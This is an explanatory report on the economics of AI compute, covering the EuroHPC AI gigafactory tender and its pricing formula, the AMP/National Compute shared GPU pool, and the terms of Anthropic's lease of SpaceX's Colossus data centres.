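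### What taxpayers risk

The same example shows what can happen once the site is running. The government pays €25 million a year whatever happens to rental prices.

| Market price per GPU-hour | Government pays | Same hours at market price | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3.50 | €25 million | €35 million | Saves €10 million |
| €2.50 | €25 million | €25 million | No difference |
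| €1.50 | €25 million | €15 million | Overpays by €10 million |

The contract costs taxpayers most when prices fall, which is when the bank needs the protection. But a government that had signed before 2026, when rental prices rose by roughly 30%, would have benefited.

Unused hours add to the government's loss when the market price falls. Suppose the price falls to €1.50 and public users need only 6 million of the 10 million hours. The government then pays €4.17 for each hour it uses. If it can resell the other 4 million hours at the market price, it recovers €6 million and its cost falls to €3.17 per hour used. But when prices are low, other owners usually have spare chips too, so buyers may be hard to find.

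It isn't entirely clear whether European governments would pay for hours they leave idle. The tender describes a guaranteed purchase, with payments for services "procured and available", which suggests they would, but the information session referred to services delivered each quarter.

Chips also age during the contract. A site that opens in late 2028 would serve its public customers until 2033, when its first chips would be five years old. EuroHPC JU already rates Nvidia's newest chip at more than seven times the performance of the H100, which went on sale in 2022. A government paying a fixed hourly price for an old chip could end up paying several times the going rate for the same work.

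Bidders have to name a binding price for the first phase now, so a price set in the winter of 2026–27 could still apply in 2033. For the second phase, EuroHPC JU will adjust the price per unit of performance:

New price = 0.8 × old price × change in inflation × change in rental prices + 0.2 × old price

The formula expresses each change as a ratio, so a 40% fall in rental prices becomes 0.6. The inflation measure combines producer prices for electronics and energy. The rental measure tracks advertised hourly prices for three kinds of chip, one each from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If inflation is zero and rental prices fall by 40%, a price of €2.50 becomes €1.70 while the market price drops to €1.50, so the public buyers get most of the benefit.

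If rental prices rise by 40% instead, the formula gives €3.30. But EuroHPC JU promises that the second-phase price won't exceed the original price for the same performance. If that ceiling holds, the consortium carries the risk of rising prices, while the public buyers keep most of the gain from falling ones. Bidders may respond by asking for a higher initial price.

### Who should qualify

In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, warned that American cloud companies could end up with the benefits of Europe's AI gigafactories. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant position. It also asked for the capacity to be reserved for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and researchers. Otherwise,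 the Forum argued, Europe would spend billions and increase the dependence it was trying to end.

The final rules require some European control. Europeans must control the company that leads each consortium, the site must be in the EU, and staff working there for the lead company or the site's host must run its critical systems. The consortium can't subcontract core technical work to companies based outside the EU. But American companies may join a consortium, and the rules don't reserve the commercial capacity for Europeans. A hyperscaler may become an anchor customer and run its own services on its part of the site, exempt from most of the sovereignty rules. Its users would still have to pass security screening, and a body made up of the Commission and the paying governments could block access agreements with foreign customers on security grounds.

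Whether this amounts to capturing a subsidy depends partly on prices. If governments and a hyperscaler both pay the market rate for their hours, the hyperscaler receives no public money, though it gains from the extra supply, as other customers do. If governments overpay, the surplus goes first to the consortium's owners, who may be European or American.

The European AI Forum makes a stronger case about dependence. A site that sells most of its capacity to one American company on a long contract will have little left for European start-ups, whoever owns the building. EuroHPC JU replies that large cloud companies can make a site commercially viable in its early years, and it expects each consortium to plan for a wider range of customers later. The scoring gives bidders only a modest reason to go further, because the criterion for European added value, which includes technological independence,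 makes up 6% of the final score, compared with 25% for the price offered to public buyers. However, bids must reach a minimum score on that criterion, and some technical criteria overlap with it.

The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to make sure that consortia can get hardware. This doesn't contradict the European AI Forum's demands, which concerned cloud companies, but it does limit how independent the sites can be. EuroHPC JU told bidders in June that anyone buying American chips would have to comply with American restrictions on their use, so the American government would have some say over who gets access even though it isn't a party to the contract. Bidders should have European software running within four years of opening, but European chips are only encouraged. Requiring European chips would probably have left the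 sites without competitive hardware.

### Competing for public money

An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for what became seven places, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. By Tullock's reasoning, the money losing bidders spend on consultants and lawyers is a cost to society unless they can use their plans elsewhere. But the number of proposals doesn't prove rent-seeking, because companies also compete hard for useful work.

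Parts of the process should limit rent-seeking. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids, and national governments have no role in choosing the winners. Competition on price also helps, because a consortium that expects a large profit can offer the public a lower price to improve its chances. In Krueger's case, the holders of import licences kept the extra profit.

The points for size are more worrying. A medium bidder that promises 50,000 chips in the first phase, twice the minimum, gains five points out of 100 in the final score. This resembles the licence rules that led firms in Krueger's study to build factories they didn't need. The incentive to overbuild is weaker here because the consortium pays most of the cost of any unused chips, and EuroHPC JU gives no points for chips above a set limit.

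Companies are more likely to lobby for government funding than over the scoring of bids. A consortium can bid only in a country whose government has pledged money, so companies have good reason to press their own governments to do so. EuroHPC JU told governments not to discuss future bids with particular consortia, but companies can still argue for the programme in general. Once seven consortia have built their first phase, they will all want the EU to find the remaining €4 billion, whether or not Europe needs the extra chips by then. No evidence of improper influence over the pledges seems to be public.

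### Ostrom's design principles

EuroHPC's layers of local sites, national governments and EU bodies can be compared with the shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Users had managed these systems successfully for generations, and Ostrom drew eight design principles from them. The systems had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions. Users helped to make the rules, watched for violations and punished first offences lightly. They had cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside governments accepted their right to organise.

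The eighth principle applies to larger systems, where small organisations are part of bigger ones. Around Valencia in Spain, the farmers on each irrigation canal elected an officer, and these officers met every week as a water court.

EuroHPC meets some of these principles. It defines who may apply, and governments that pay more get more computing time. It also divides work between levels, with local staff helping users, governments allocating their own shares and EuroHPC JU setting the common rules.

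But farmers built Valencia's system from the bottom up, whereas the EU and national governments set EuroHPC's rules. A start-up with a playground allocation has no vote on how the queue works or how much time large projects get. EuroHPC is nested in the way a federal government is, which falls short of what Ostrom described.

The comparison with Ostrom's model is weaker still for the gigafactories. Ostrom was mainly concerned with resources that are hard to fence off and easy to overuse, whereas a data centre's owner can exclude a user by closing an account. The gigafactories will be private businesses that sell most of their time to paying customers, and the governments that buy time, rather than the people who use it, will hold the seats on their public oversight bodies. The AI Factories could move closer to Ostrom's model if the users of each machine elected a council with a say over its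 queue and sent delegates to EuroHPC's board.

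## National Compute, a private pool of spare capacity

National Compute is an American company that combines AI chips from several cloud providers and laboratories in one pool, the National Compute Grid. Researchers, companies and government agencies can buy time on the grid and pay only for what they use. The company appears to have grown out of AMP, a start-up that the investor Anjney Midha founded in January 2026 to help small AI laboratories buy compute together and share their spare capacity.

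Small laboratories often can't buy just the compute they need. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, by a strategist at the compute vendor io.net, gives the example of a British company that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has raised its minimum contract from one year to three. On a three-year contract, the British company would pay for almost 20 times as many hours as it needs, unless it found someone to take the rest. A start-up signed a contract for GPUs and then had to wait three more months because a bigger customer had offered three times the price.

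Chips also take up much of a young company's budget. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) mentions several companies that spent more than 80% of their initial funding on GPUs.

### From Oxygen to National Compute

Midha was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he designed a compute programme called Oxygen. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, he said Oxygen guaranteed each start-up a minimum amount of compute and let it use more at short notice. AMP follows the same design, and its two lead engineers had built a similar system inside Google.

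AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) reports that $1.3 billion in private capital had been committed to the project by May. Midha had been trying to raise over $10 billion, according to The Information. The founding members include Periodic Labs, which uses AI to search for new materials, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, the voice companies ElevenLabs and Sesame, and the French developer Mistral. The backers include Andreessen Horowitz and the cloud companies Vultr and Cirrascale.

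The name National Compute came to public attention in October 2026. According to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian account of a Politico report, the company planned to give $100 million of compute credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. But MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reproduced the White House's list of pledges, which includes $100 million from AMP and doesn't mention National Compute. Midha is a co-founder of National Compute, and Vultr backs both companies. The two are probably one venture under two names, or parts of the same group, though neither seems to have explained their legal relationship.

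How much compute the gift will provide is unclear. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House gave no delivery period and didn't explain how the companies valued their credits. At $4 per GPU-hour, a round figure that Midha used in June, $100 million would buy 25 million hours, enough to run about 2,850 chips for a year.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

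AMP is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In Delaware, where most large American start-ups register, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. They must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has served that purpose.

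The law doesn't limit profits, require low prices or oblige the company to serve everyone who asks. Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to strike the balance, so a university that AMP turned away would have no claim. The shareholders normally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them.

AMP has also promised to put part of its profits up to 2030 into a public wealth fund, which it estimates at about $500 million. The money would go mainly to local communities as direct payments. This promise goes beyond what the law requires, but it depends on profits that AMP has yet to make.

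Members would have firmer control if they owned the pool. American Municipal Power, which is unrelated to AMP despite the shared initials, is a non-profit that buys electricity for more than 130 communities in nine states. The communities own and govern it, and it sells them power at the purchase price plus fees. AMP, by contrast, has outside investors who expect a return.

### How the pool works

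AMP owns no data centres or GPUs. It uses investors' money to buy capacity from data centre operators, and member laboratories add their own money or other resources. The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that some laboratories may share training data or even models with the other members.

Each laboratory then has a base load, compute that it can always use. When it needs more, scheduling software looks for free chips elsewhere in the pool. Midha said Google handled this internally by having teams queue jobs and bid for chips with a limited supply of credits. A team that bid ten credits could interrupt another team's five-credit job. Interruptions are tolerable in training because the software regularly saves its progress. If it saves once an hour, an interruption wastes half an hour of work on average. A service that answers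 customers' questions can't stop like this, so it needs guaranteed capacity.

Latent Space's host objected that Google's credit market had spread its chips over too many projects, and blamed that market for Google's failure to build GPT first. Midha replied by describing how AMP is organised, which didn't really answer the objection. The objection applies less to separate companies than to teams in one firm, since nobody expects AMP's members to agree on a single best project. But a member that wants to commit everything to one huge training run may still find a shared pool frustrating.

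AMP supplies compute at cost to the companies it invests in and resells any excess at "a modest profit", according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. National Compute's customers can buy time as they need it, reserve larger amounts, or connect their own machines to the grid. They are promised that they will pay only for what they use, which could mean hours or completed work. If a job takes 1,000 hours on one chip and 1,500 on another, a customer who pays $4 an hour for either will want the faster one. If the price per job were fixed, the pool would bear the extra cost of using the slower one.

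### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose ten laboratories each need 1,000 chips a fifth of the time and none at other times. If they buy separately, they need 10,000 chips and use 20% of them on average. If they share, and their busy periods fall at random, the chance that exactly k of them are busy at once is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k laboratories from ten. The chances for zero to four busy laboratories add up to 96.7%, so 4,000 chips cover all demand about 97% of the time.

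| Chips in the pool | Time when all demand is covered | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 68% | 76% |
| 3,000 | 88% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 97% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 20% |

At $4 per GPU-hour, 10,000 chips cost $350 million a year and 4,000 cost $140 million. The cost of each hour a laboratory uses falls from $20 to about $8, which is still twice the rent because half of the pool sits idle. If the pool sold its idle hours for $2 each to users whose jobs can wait, the laboratories' cost would fall to about $6 per hour used.

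A laboratory would run into shortages more often than 3% of the time, because it looks for chips only when it is busy. At those times, there is about a 9% chance that four or more of the other nine laboratories are busy too. But most shortages are small, and only about 2% of total demand has to wait.

Larger pools do better because random peaks even out. With 100 such laboratories, 28,000 chips would cover all demand 98% of the time at about 71% utilisation.

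The saving depends on the laboratories' busy periods being unrelated. If all ten are busy at once, they need 10,000 chips again. A pool of 4,000 would then leave 60% of demand unmet at every peak and sit idle the rest of the time, for a utilisation of 20%.

Even a small overlap in busy periods greatly increases unmet demand. Suppose all ten peak together for 5% of the year, about 18 days, and the rest of their busy periods fall at random. Each still needs chips a fifth of the time, but the share of demand that 4,000 chips can't meet rises from 2% to about 16%.

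Members of a compute pool most need spare chips during a shortage, when the other members are least likely to have any. AI laboratories can easily be busy at the same time. A competitor's new model may push them all to speed up their next releases, and rising demand for AI products affects most of them. AMP's members work on different things, which should make their demand overlap less, but two of them make voice models. Midha said in June that AMP had expected to have plenty of excess capacity by the end of the year, but that within six weeks it was "all gone" and founders were texting him to ask for 50 servers at a time.

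### How much compute is idle

Estimates of idle capacity range widely, partly because people measure different things. Midha distinguished two measures. Node utilisation is the share of machines in a data centre that have a job. At Google, he said, 96% was standard and even 95% counted as an outage. Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, measures how hard the working chips are working. For a training run it is

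MFU = calculations the model needs ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × time).

Midha put the best results today at 60–70%. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached about 21% and Google's PaLM about 46%, according to Latent Space.

A laboratory with 1,000 chips might have jobs on 960 of them and run those jobs at 30% MFU. It could accurately report its utilisation as 96% or 29%, but either way only the 40 idle chips are free to lend. Pooling can put those 40 to use, but the laboratory needs better software or networking to get more from the 960 already running jobs.

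AMP estimates that 30–40% of computing capacity inside independent AI laboratories is idle. Sources reports this as idle FLOPs, or calculations, but taken literally, that would mean these laboratories have an MFU of 60–70%, which Midha says matches the best in the world. AMP is more likely to be counting chips that aren't running a job. If so, the figure supports the case for a pool, though AMP has a commercial interest in the pool and doesn't appear to have published the data.

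TechRadar cites a much lower figure, from an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters that found average GPU utilisation of 5%. The article concludes that companies pay for roughly 20 times the capacity they need. But an average over clusters can mislead. Suppose 99 small clusters have ten chips each and use 5% of them, while one large cluster uses 90% of its 10,000 chips. Average utilisation per cluster is about 6%, yet 82% of all the chips are in use. Many companies may waste GPUs on small jobs even if there are no large blocks of idle chips on which to train a model.

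Chips can sit idle during a shortage because companies buy enough for their busiest day and keep what they have, since they can't be sure of getting more later. In Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute*, Midha also blamed contracts that make laboratories pay for capacity they often don't use. Companies might lend spare chips to a pool if it reliably returned them on request and their cloud contracts allowed it.

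### Megawatts promised and chips running

National Compute aims to pool two gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and Antena 3 reports that 750 megawatts have been "allocated". That much power would run about 690,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of power to chips that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. But "allocated" could mean that suppliers have set the power aside or that customers have reserved it. Either way, the chips may not be running yet.

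AMP's earlier figures show how far apart plans and working machines can be.

| Amount | When reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips | May 2026 | Running |
| 200 megawatts | May 2026 | Due by the end of 2026 |
| 1.9 gigawatts | May 2026 | Target for the next five years |
| 1.2 gigawatts | June 2026 | Planned base load, not all secured |
| 750 megawatts | October 2026 | "Allocated" |

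In the June interview, Midha first said that AMP had 1.2 gigawatts, then explained that this figure was for demand and that AMP hadn't secured all of it. He estimated that members would also need about six gigawatts for their busiest periods over the next four years.

Money is another constraint. Midha valued 1.2 gigawatts at about $40 billion of cloud spending, and the $1.3 billion that AMP had raised would cover only about 3% of that. The rest would have to come from members' payments, loans or suppliers willing to be paid later. No published figure seems to show how many chips an outsider can book today, so it is safer for a researcher with no connection to AMP to treat the 750 megawatts as a plan.

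### The comparison with electricity grids

Midha models AMP on PJM Interconnection, which coordinates the electricity grid for more than 65 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. PJM owns no power plants or transmission lines. It forecasts demand and tells power plants how much to produce, generally using the cheapest plants first, within the limits of what the lines can carry.

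Midha explained that before power grids, many factories ran their own generators at half capacity. A steel works that needed extra power at night could share with a shoe factory that needed it by day, so the town could manage with fewer generators. AMP wants laboratories to share computing capacity in the same way.

Compute is easier to pool than electricity in one respect, because a training run can often wait until the morning. A compute pool can therefore delay low-priority jobs and keep fewer spare chips. PJM has to pay for power plants that stand ready for the hottest afternoons, since users such as hospitals need electricity immediately.

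Compute is less uniform than electricity, which is the same by the time it reaches a factory whether it came from a gas plant or a wind farm. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) notes that simple, interchangeable commodities are the easiest to trade, and that even oil futures needed standard grades such as Brent crude. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes to run on Google's. A large training run also needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so four groups of 1,000 chips in four states can't easily do the work of 4,000 in one building.

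In the earlier example, if five of the ten laboratories can use only Nvidia chips and the other five only Google's, the 4,000 chips become two pools of 2,000. Both pools then cover their members' demand only 89% of the time, down from 97%. To get back above 97%, the laboratories would need 6,000 chips.

Data has to move too. Copying one petabyte, a plausible size for a large collection of video, takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If 1,000 chips rented at $4 an hour each sit idle during the copy, the delay costs about $89,000. A laboratory can avoid most of this delay by copying its data in advance, but only if it knows where it will be working. Text is much quicker to move, since fifteen trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes, which the same connection can carry in 80 minutes.

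Midha acknowledges that compute isn't interchangeable today. AMP tries to work around this in its scheduling and contracts, and Midha says many other companies are working on parts of the problem. For example, the start-up MatX designed its chips to fit data centres built for Nvidia's. That makes MatX's chips easier to install, though developers still have to adapt their software.

Financial companies are trying to standardise compute as well. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes several plans for futures contracts on GPU rental prices. When the article was published, no such contract had regulatory approval, and one large exchange had postponed its planned October launch. The American regulator has asked for public comments on compute futures. Even if these contracts succeed, they can protect a laboratory against price rises but will not supply it with chips where it needs them.

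### Competitors in the same pool

AMP's members compete for customers, researchers and sometimes the same chips. Whoever runs the scheduler can tell when a laboratory is preparing a large training run and, in a shortage, decides which one waits. Members therefore need to trust AMP not to pass on what it learns or favour one of them.

AMP's financial interests make it harder to believe Midha's claim that it is a neutral coordinator. The same holding company owns Foundry, an investment business that starts and funds AI laboratories, including Periodic Labs. Midha said AMP's fund invested a few hundred million dollars in Anthropic in 2026, and Midha also sits on Mistral's board. If Periodic Labs and a laboratory in which AMP has no stake both needed the last 1,000 chips, AMP would profit from favouring Periodic.

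PJM had a similar problem. It began in 1927 as an agreement among three utilities and became fully independent only in 1997. Federal rules now bar its board and staff from having a financial stake in the companies that trade in its markets, and a federal regulator oversees its charges. AMP has no equivalent regulator, but it could voluntarily adopt some of the same safeguards, for instance by publishing its allocation rules and letting an outside auditor check the scheduler's records.

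Midha answers that close relationships make pooling possible. Laboratories, chip makers and data centres are reluctant to show one another their plans, but an investor they all trust can bring them together. That may work well among a few companies that already know Midha, but it offers little reassurance to companies that don't.

Success could also make AMP a gatekeeper. The companies it invests in receive compute at cost while others pay more, so a start-up might have to sell AMP a stake to get the better price. National Compute's Grid Defense programme also lets government agencies run confidential tests on AI models through the grid. Developers decide whether to release a model after the tests, but many could come to depend on one company for both their chips and their standing with the government.

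Midha wants the grid to become an open protocol that anyone can join as a buyer or a supplier. In June the working version connected only a group of laboratories, universities and other trusted parties. AMP had set aside about 2,000 H100s for non-profit users such as university laboratories, so the grid served some users who couldn't pay. In October, National Compute opened applications for Grid Defense to people with government, military and university email addresses, and offered each public-sector user $100 of credits, enough for 25 GPU-hours at $4 an hour.

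The opposite worry is that members could use their combined size to force down suppliers' prices. Periodic Labs' chief executive, Liam Fedus, told the New York Times that the coalition's ultimate value is collective bargaining. Small firms often buy together, and competition law generally becomes a concern only when a group is large enough to depress prices across a market. AMP is far smaller than that. Its 200 megawatts would be about a tenth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and suppliers who dislike its terms have plenty of other customers. A glut of chips would give AMP more bargaining power, but its members would then need a pool less.

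## Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's data centres

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, so it also owns Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the newer Colossus 2. The monthly fee has since more than doubled, and from January 2027 either company can give notice to end the lease.

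### How the terms changed

SpaceX had to describe the lease because it was about to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that nearly $45 billion was the total for three years. The first prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, said that either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, added that neither side could give notice in the first three months and put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites.

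Anthropic sold its own shares in November. Its 26 October filing describes a much larger deal, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the new figures.

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Reduced or different fees at first | May and June 2026 | Until all the capacity is delivered |
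| End date | May 2029 | 2029, month not given |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First chance to give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The totals assume that neither company ends the lease early. Under the June terms, Anthropic had committed to about six months, which would have cost at most $7.5 billion. Under the October terms, if either company gives notice as soon as it can, Anthropic will pay no more than about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the maximum.

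In November, an account of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts spread on the social network X. According to it, the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) noted that neither company had confirmed the account and that there was no known cancellation notice.

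### What Anthropic pays per GPU-hour

A month has about 730 hours. If the original $1.25 billion paid only for the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, the price would be

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730) ≈ $7.80 per GPU-hour.

This is too high, because the fee also covers chips at Colossus 2. Dividing by all 325,000 chips gives about $5.27.

According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), the capacity Anthropic added at Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's GB200, whose chips are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations. If every chip at Colossus 1 counts as an H100 and the other 105,000 are all GB200s, the lease provides about 480,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $3.55 an hour each. The fee also covers ordinary processors, storage and fast networking.

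The price per chip is harder to work out from the October terms, because neither company seems to have published a new chip count. For comparison, *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, also with 90 days' notice. That comes to about $11.46 per GPU-hour if the fee covers no other chips. Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 chips at Google's price, or about 810,000 at Anthropic's original average price. Anthropic's higher bill could therefore reflect many more chips, or mostly newer and more expensive ones.

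### Rental prices in the wider market

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, publishes an index of one-year H100 contracts based on prices that buyers and sellers report. The index rose from about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The Ornn Compute Price Index uses prices from completed short-term rentals. Its April 2026 price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, was $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. The indices cover different chips and contract lengths, so the gap between $2.35 and $4.08 doesn't measure how much prices rose.

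Anthropic's original price of about $3.55 per H100-equivalent was roughly 50% above the SemiAnalysis figure for March. Prices may have risen further by May, and Anthropic was also leasing many chips at once with a short commitment.

Company filings suggest that short-term compute was still expensive in the autumn. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute on multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't name the supplier, but SpaceX earned $5.03 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

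### Why SpaceX rented to a competitor

SpaceX was getting little work out of its chips. The Information reported in the spring that xAI's utilisation was about 11%. That figure was apparently model FLOPs utilisation, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle. The low utilisation helps to explain the deal, because a tenant that runs the same chips at 40% gets between three and four times as much work from each hour, and can afford to pay more for that hour than it was worth to the owner.

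SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business lost $2.5 billion on operations in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $818 million, and spent another $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings. The original lease alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter. The chips lose value even when they aren't used well, so holding on to them until SpaceX needed them all for Grok would have been costly.

The AI business's revenue had reached $7.56 billion by the third quarter, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally* (2026). The business, which includes Grok subscriptions and advertising on X as well as compute leasing, made up about 52% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that renting out compute now provides more than half of SpaceX's income. This overstates leasing's share in the third quarter, though it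 may have become true after Google's lease began in October.

Renting to outsiders also changes how a company treats its own projects. An experiment that uses 10,000 chips for a week takes 1.68 million GPU-hours, which SpaceX could have sold for about $9 million at Anthropic's original price. Udinmwen's article reports that Musk told engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired, and that he has sidelined Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator. Musk also suggested that selling compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. But leasing compute helps a competitor improve its models, which is awkward for a company that wants to lead in AI.

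### Why Anthropic accepted

Anthropic needed chips quickly. It owned almost none at the end of 2025, and by the spring its customers were regularly reaching their usage limits. HotHardware reports that some customers had started moving their work to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. After the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its coding tool, and stopped lowering limits at busy times.

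Building a data centre would have taken Anthropic far too long. A new 100-megawatt site usually takes about two years, according to SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX opened the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days by converting an old factory, but few companies have matched that. By leasing the finished site, Anthropic could start using it within weeks.

Even expensive compute can be worth renting if customers are waiting. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and earned $11.6 billion, or about $2.07 per dollar of compute. Additional compute might earn less than this average. In the third quarter, when Anthropic used much more short-term compute, the average fell to $1.72.

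### The hold-up problem

A 90-day notice period gives a tenant too little time to replace hundreds of thousands of chips. This creates what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one party has made an investment that is worth more inside the relationship than outside it, so the other can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher pays a printer $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the cost of buying and running the press. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the printer has installed the press, the publisher can cut its offer to a little over $3,500, saving almost $2,000 a day, and the printer will still do better by accepting. A printer who expects this may not buy the press.

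Oliver Williamson added that the problem can appear even when many suppliers compete for a contract at the start, because after the winner and the customer have adapted to each other, both find it costly to switch.

SpaceX isn't much like the printer, at least during a shortage, since other AI companies can use its chips. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily find new customers if Anthropic left. Anthropic can also run its software on Nvidia chips outside Colossus, but it is vulnerable because finding them would take time.

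Suppose SpaceX's other potential customers would also pay $3.1 billion a month for the capacity. Anthropic would need six months to arrange a replacement at that price. Until then, equivalent emergency rentals would cost $4.1 billion a month. The notice period covers the first three months. For the next three, SpaceX could charge up to $1 billion a month extra before leaving became cheaper for Anthropic. SpaceX's threat to end the lease is therefore worth up to $3 billion, and a six-month notice period would remove it.

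If other customers were also willing to pay $4.1 billion, SpaceX would be charging the market price, and the extra $1 billion would be a scarcity rent rather than a hold-up. The fee rose from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion between May and October, but Anthropic was apparently getting more capacity too, and there is no public evidence that SpaceX used the notice period to force the price up.

Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term, and that a renewal could be cheaper or more expensive, or might not happen. Business Insider's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed the compute back. The promise isn't a contract, but SpaceX has a reason to keep it because treating Anthropic badly would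 put off other customers.

Anthropic could also have leverage over SpaceX, because its payments of $9.3 billion a quarter would be 25–28% of the revenue that SpaceX forecasts for early 2027. If chips became plentiful and SpaceX could re-let the space only at a much lower price, Anthropic could demand a discount by threatening to leave.

Klein and his colleagues expected firms to protect themselves with long contracts or by owning the asset, and Anthropic is moving in that direction. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable. Anthropic has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, to lease chips itself and house them in data centres that partners run for it. These arrangements make eviction less likely, but Anthropic will have to keep paying under the long contracts even if it doesn't need all the chips.

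### Can SpaceX evict Anthropic for harming humanity?

When the deal became public, Musk said that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI took actions that harm humanity. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) called this an alleged clause in the contract and suggested that Musk could evict Anthropic "in a heartbeat".

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the lease has a clause about harm to humanity, because SpaceX did not publish the contracts. American companies normally have to file a contract on which their business substantially depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the regulator this rule didn't apply because it could easily find other customers and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The prospectus's account of the lease mentions the notice period and SpaceX's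 ability to move capacity back to its own projects, but not the clause.

If the right exists, its importance depends on how quickly SpaceX could use it. SpaceX will soon be able to end both agreements without a reason, so a clause with the same 90 days' notice would add little. A right to cut off access immediately, or during the initial period, would be much more serious. Anthropic would also need to know who decides what counts as harm, because a vague standard applied by a competitor's chief executive would give it very little security. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Musk used those words about Claude in February, three months before the deal.

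### Long contracts and small buyers

Anthropic could get a short lease on an enormous number of chips, while small companies have to sign for years. CoreWeave, for example, raised its minimum contract from one year to three. A start-up with $2 million can sign a one-year contract for 64 H100s, which costs about $1.3 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. A three-year contract has the same monthly bill but commits the start-up to about $4 million, so it can't safely sign.

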